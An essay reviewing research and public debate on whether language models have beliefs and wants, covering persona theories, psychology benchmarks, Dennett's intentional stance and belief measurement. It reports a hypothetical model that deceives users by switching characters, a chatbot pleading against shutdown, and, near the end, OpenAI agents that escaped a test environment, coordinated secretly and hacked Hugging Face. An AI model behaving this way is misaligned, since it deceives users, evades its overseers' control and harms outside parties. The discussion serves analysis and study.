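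They illustrate the router with a model whose developers reward it for being knowledgeable but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies. Or it might usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob truthfully says that he doesn't know, and Alice never has to answer. The system deceives its user although neither character lies, so a researcher who checked only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

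Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives "Please write me a poem about cats" as bare text, without the formatting that marks a conversation, it produces lines of technical data, as if the sentence came from a programmer's file, rather than writing a poem or pursuing a scheme. A purely pre-trained model might respond in much the same way.

A coin-flip test counts against the opposite extreme, the view that a post-trained model still only predicts text. Researchers wrote a message in the user's voice in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to find the most harmful way to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails"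 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants with other tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped. The pre-trained model that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 from typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

A pure predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land the way the Assistant would like, so post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues do not present this as support for their theory. The result would follow either from a shoggoth that had come to share the Assistant's preferences or from an operating system in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into everything else the model writes.

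Marks and colleagues think their theory could become less useful as developers expand post-training. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a human character. More post-training gives it more opportunity to do so. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this happening during 2025, however, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

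Marks and colleagues are less convincing on strange errors. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake one wouldn't expect from a human character who is good at mathematics. They compare this to a novel in which a scientist says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know any better. The character is still meant to be a competent scientist, and the error is the novelist's. That may well be right about 9.11, but if every inhuman act could be explained this way, no behaviour could count against the theory. They say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message, would count against it. Such output is hard to tell from a blunder without looking inside the model.

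### Do assistants answer as people do?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested behaviour on a far larger scale. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and post-trained versions of the same models, assigned to the key each participant pressed.

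Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These drops are small, since psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect, but the gap is growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the pre-trained models kept getting better at predicting people. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because their single best guesses about participants also became less accurate.

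The drop was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models pick up human biases and rules of thumb, which training in correct reasoning then overwrites. Post-training need not have this effect. Centaur, which researchers post-trained on human choices in psychology experiments, predicted people better than its pre-trained version did, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not seen.

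This does not contradict Marks and colleagues, despite the paper's title. A pre-trained model can simulate anyone, including a distracted student who presses the wrong key. Post-training makes it consistently simulate one knowledgeable character who tries to be right. Such a person would not represent the average participant well, so we would expect some drop under the persona selection model. Binz and colleagues also did not examine motives or internal representations, and they did not test Claude, the source of most of Marks and colleagues' examples.

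Their results limit what Marks and colleagues can mean by calling assistants "astonishingly human-like". An assistant may express frustration over a difficult bug just as a programmer would, yet predict human errors less accurately than the pre-trained model it came from. Describing a person to a model doesn't make it a good substitute for that person either. When Binz and colleagues supplied participants' age, gender, nationality and other details, the models' predictions of individual responses hardly changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

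### Does good character spread as easily as bad?

If training on insecure code can make the Assistant malicious in general, training on good conduct ought to make it good in general. Two Anthropic publications from 2026 give different impressions of how well this works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though they had been trained as advisers. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape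 Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues had run into the same problem. When they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. Their successes show that good character can spread, but Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of attempts and is the better guide to what usually happens.

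One possible reason for the difference is that an unrequested security hole, as in the insecure code, is strong evidence about a character, because honest programmers almost never write one. A good answer to a familiar kind of test is weak evidence, because both a decent character and one that behaves well only in tests would give it. If each would give it 99% of the time, a thousand such answers would not change the odds between them (author's calculation). Advice to a stranger about a hard choice may reveal more, since it has to include reasons.

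## When is it right to say that an AI believes or wants something?

People credited programs with minds long before any program could pass for a person. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that searched a typed message for keywords and replied with a stock phrase or the user's own words rearranged. One version imitated a psychotherapist and, when a user mentioned a wife, asked to hear more about the family. James Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Weizenbaum's secretary understood how the program worked but still wanted him out of the room while she used it. Weizenbaum concluded that a few minutes with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

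Computer scientists now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to think a program understands because it can hold a conversation. The secretary's wish for privacy is weaker evidence of this than Weizenbaum's remark suggests, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary understands them.

Later cases are clearer. In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Google disagreed and fired him the next month. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude, which he had renamed Claudia. Claude had told him that it did not know whether it had an inner life. According to Gleick, Dawkins then showed it a novel he was writing and was so impressed by its response that he exclaimed, "You may not know you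 are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Dawkins treated Claude's subtle reading of the novel as evidence of feeling, when it was evidence of ability.

Milder versions of such impressions are common. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents and reported in 2024 that 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. People who used ChatGPT more often were more inclined to think so.

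The ELIZA effect cannot show that these people are wrong, because they would probably react the same way to a program that did understand them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) replies that models often become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent program might simply produce a stronger illusion. Both points are fair, so the impression is weak evidence either way.

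### Parrots and role players

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known warning against reading meaning into a language model's output in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to the statistics of its training data, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the meaning because people are used to a text having an author.

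The claim about readers has held up well, but the claim about models has been a poor guide to what they can do. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, points out that sceptics were still making fun of the idea of working AI agents in April 2025. By 2026 models were solving what he calls a flood of long-standing mathematical problems, and a new proof can't be a repetition of what people wrote. Goedecke admits that sceptics could have been wrong about models' abilities and still be right that models are unlike people.

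Bender is as strict as before in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), where she and Nanna Inie recommend describing systems by what people build and use them for, and naming people rather than systems as the ones who act. In an earlier op-ed for Tech Policy Press, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, they argued that even performing a task flawlessly would not make a system intelligent. By that definition, no achievement could count against their view, so it doesn't help predict what a system will do next.

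In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London wrote that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds then proposed, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describing a chatbot as playing a character. If a chatbot pleads for its life when a user threatens to shut it down, we can say that it is playing someone who is afraid, without saying that the model is afraid. The persona selection model builds on this idea.

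In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. Many readers had taken his 2022 paper to mean that language models could never have beliefs, which he denied, and he regretted some of his wording. He argued that the word originally belongs to situations such as someone looking into a pot to find out whether it is full of water, then acting on what they have seen. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and a simple chatbot can't look into the pot. But the need for caution lessens as developers add vision, the ability to open web pages and run code, and finally a robot body.

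By that standard, today's agents are high on the scale. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line has found something out and acted on it, much like the person with the pot. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan and Beth Singler wrote that current models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots, but they saw little reason to take a model's own claims of consciousness seriously.

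### Three ways to predict a chess program

When Shanahan speaks loosely of what ChatGPT "thinks", he is following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Suppose you are playing against the chess program Stockfish. You could take the physical stance and calculate its next move from the voltages in the computer's chips, which is possible in principle but hopelessly difficult. You could take the design stance, assume that the computer works as its makers intended, and step through the code. Or you could take the intentional stance and treat the program as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the position on the board. If you attack its queen with a pawn, you then expect it to move the queen unless it has a better move.

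The intentional stance is by far the quickest of the three, and the prediction about the queen would hold for any strong program, however it is coded. It is also the riskiest, because a bug can make the program give away its queen, and you would have to read the code to understand why.

Dennett thought that this kind of success is all there is to having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, quotes his 1981 statement that a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The paper applies this view, which philosophers call interpretationism, to agents built on language models. One such agent, in a simulated town, had a starting description that gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents in that town consult their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something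 new.

Saying that a system has beliefs is justified when doing so predicts behaviour that simpler descriptions miss. Without this condition, interpretationism would attribute beliefs to almost everything. You could say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but "it turns the heating on below 19°C" predicts everything the thermostat does, so the beliefs add nothing. With Stockfish, you couldn't use an equally short description of the code or the voltages to predict that the queen is about to move.

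*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is harmless with thermostats but misleading with language models, because their output is sophisticated enough that people keep attributing mental states to them long after this has stopped being a mere convenience. Its examples are users who credit a chatbot with empathy or concern. These cases are a good reason not to infer feelings from fluent sympathy, but they don't count against ascribing a belief that correctly predicts what a model will do.

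### The machine with all the answers

Ned Block raised a more basic objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time you type something, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as yours and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the people who compiled the conversations had done all the thinking. If he is right, behaving as if it has beliefs isn't enough for something to have them.

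Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) replies in part that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than listing every item. A row of 1,000 alternating black and white squares contains a real pattern, because a few words describe the whole row. By this test, beliefs are real when a few of them predict a great deal of behaviour, even with some mistakes. But the conversations in Block's machine would show such a pattern too. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or say that the pattern belongs to the people who wrote its lines.

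The size of the list matters more for actual systems. Suppose a user could say only 1,000 sensible things at each turn, and a conversation lasts 30 turns. The machine would need to store 10<sup>90</sup> conversations (author's calculation), while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A language model with a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) adjustable settings is far too small to be Block's machine, so it must produce most of its replies from regularities it has learned. Block's example still shows that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee a mind, but it gives no reason to think a language model works by looking up the answers.

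Someone who sides with Block can require more than behaviour. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that carries information about the world and helps produce action in the right way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Ben Levinstein examine both views and note that a model might represent the world internally but behave too haphazardly to count as having beliefs and desires.

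In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, because models can invent names. If a model merely passes on what people have written, as a library does, even a new sentence could get its meaning from the human texts behind it. But it is harder to explain in this way how a model can make up a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing, since no earlier text connects the two. Beliefs and intentions would easily explain how the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald make no claim about consciousness.

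### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure whether models behave too haphazardly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from a definition by Goldstein and Lederman. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

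For every case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked in different ways how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0,

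where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For each prompt, α sets how readily the model says yes and β how sharply its answer depends on z. Because β is positive, a stronger belief must always make "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and the test would be empty.

The researchers estimated z, a single hidden number, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

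Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. In one, the model had to say yes if the event's probability, p, was above a third. In another, it could take a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. That bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which is also when p is above a third. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities, while the strongest were nearly consistent.

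This is good evidence that belief is a useful concept for capable models, though only for one-off judgements about a yes-or-no fact. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with each threshold would also pass. We wouldn't need to talk about the spreadsheet's beliefs because we could read its short formula, but nobody has such a formula for a language model. The experiment is weaker evidence about wanting, because the prompts often told the models what was at stake. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still refuse to use the word "belief".

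Researchers have also asked what exactly has the belief. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with the same model can therefore hold noticeably different beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes the mind to the character that emerges in a conversation, and this character could persist even if several models took turns producing its words. To predict an agent, it is safer to ask what that agent has seen and written so far than what "Claude" or "GPT" believes.

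### The argument over the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, coordinated in secret and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in what he called plain English. He named two of the agents Philip and Alexander, and described three successive AI "civilizations" whose members became "giddy with excitement" and died for the cause.

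The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Seth wrote that agents do not feel, assume, think or want anything, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He argued that describing them as if they did distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument on 31 August in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

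Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had objected to such language the day before Patel's essay appeared. She was responding to Yudkowsky, who had written that agents showed self-sacrificing altruism toward their swarm and that this was bad news. She urged AI safety researchers to stay rigorous and drop loaded words such as "suicide" when describing an agent shutting down.

Her colleague Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher at DeepMind, warned of the opposite danger, arguing that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) cites both philosophers to reject a popular theory that Google's staff see AI as ordinary technology while Anthropic's humanise it. Hurley found that neither employer nor profession predicted people's views on this.

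Much of the disagreement came from treating three questions as one: what best predicts the agents' behaviour, whether they experience anything, and who is responsible for what they did.

Seth's comparison with water fails on prediction. Stockfish also follows its code, and it is still useful to know that it will protect its queen. Goedecke argues that picturing the agents as broadly human-like explains why they divided into planners and workers, why some argued or refused to cooperate, and why others sacrificed themselves for the group. Someone who pictures only a computer program needs a new theory for each of these behaviors. Even critics found it hard to avoid the language of purpose. The economist Christian Catalini told people to stop anthropomorphizing, but in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) he explains that the agents were "solving the problem" that developers had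 repeatedly trained them on. His point about training is good, and it is compatible with saying that the agents wanted a high score, because training explains how they came to want it.

But Goedecke was explaining events that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them. Some human terms can be checked against an agent's next action, as when we say that it was trying to get a better score or believed that others would help it. "Giddy" would need to predict something as well, for instance that the agent became careless after a success. In an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel defended his choice of words by saying that he would use them for an alien species that behaved this way. The agents themselves wrote of their "collective" and of "sacrifice", but this is weak evidence because they learned their vocabulary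 from people, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe a method of addition that it doesn't use.

People online also disagreed about the word "sacrifice". Some thought the agents had given themselves up for the swarm, and others thought they were about to be stopped anyway and had nothing to lose. Seth replied that it was neither, since agents are not alive. But the two explanations predict different behaviour. If the agents acted because they had nothing to lose, those with plenty of time left to run should have refused. Investigators could check the records for that difference without deciding whether an agent can die. Kasirzadeh's advice is useful here because the word "suicide" suggests that the agents overcame a fear of death, as a person who gives up their life does, and their actions alone don't show that.

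Deciding whether an AI has experiences requires other evidence. Seth was confident that the agents feel nothing. Goedecke thinks nobody knows, and objects that Seth's arguments justify doubt about AI consciousness but not near-certainty that it is absent. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), considers the chance that AIs are sentient vanishingly small. Yet he largely agrees with an OpenAI researcher known as Roon that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than avoiding human terms at all costs. These views are consistent, since, as Goedecke puts it, Hamlet wants justice although he is only words on a page. Seth's worry about AI rights is a reason to make clear that "wants" implies no feeling, but it is not evidence about what the agents feel.

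Responsibility for an AI's actions doesn't depend on whether the AI believes or wants anything. Goedecke observes that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that interns have minds. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise argues that companies can be responsible for models that they don't fully control. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two rival accounts, an outbreak of machine society and an ordinary security lapse. Both can be partly right, because leaving powerful agents in a poorly secured test is a failure whether one calls them a civilization or a script.

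Seth and Catalini could still be right that stories about scheming agents draw attention away from the company. An experiment could test this effect on readers by describing the same events to people in different words and asking whom they blame. Words that don't humanize machines may mislead readers too. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) also objects to the word "lab", which makes a commercial company sound like a neutral research institute.
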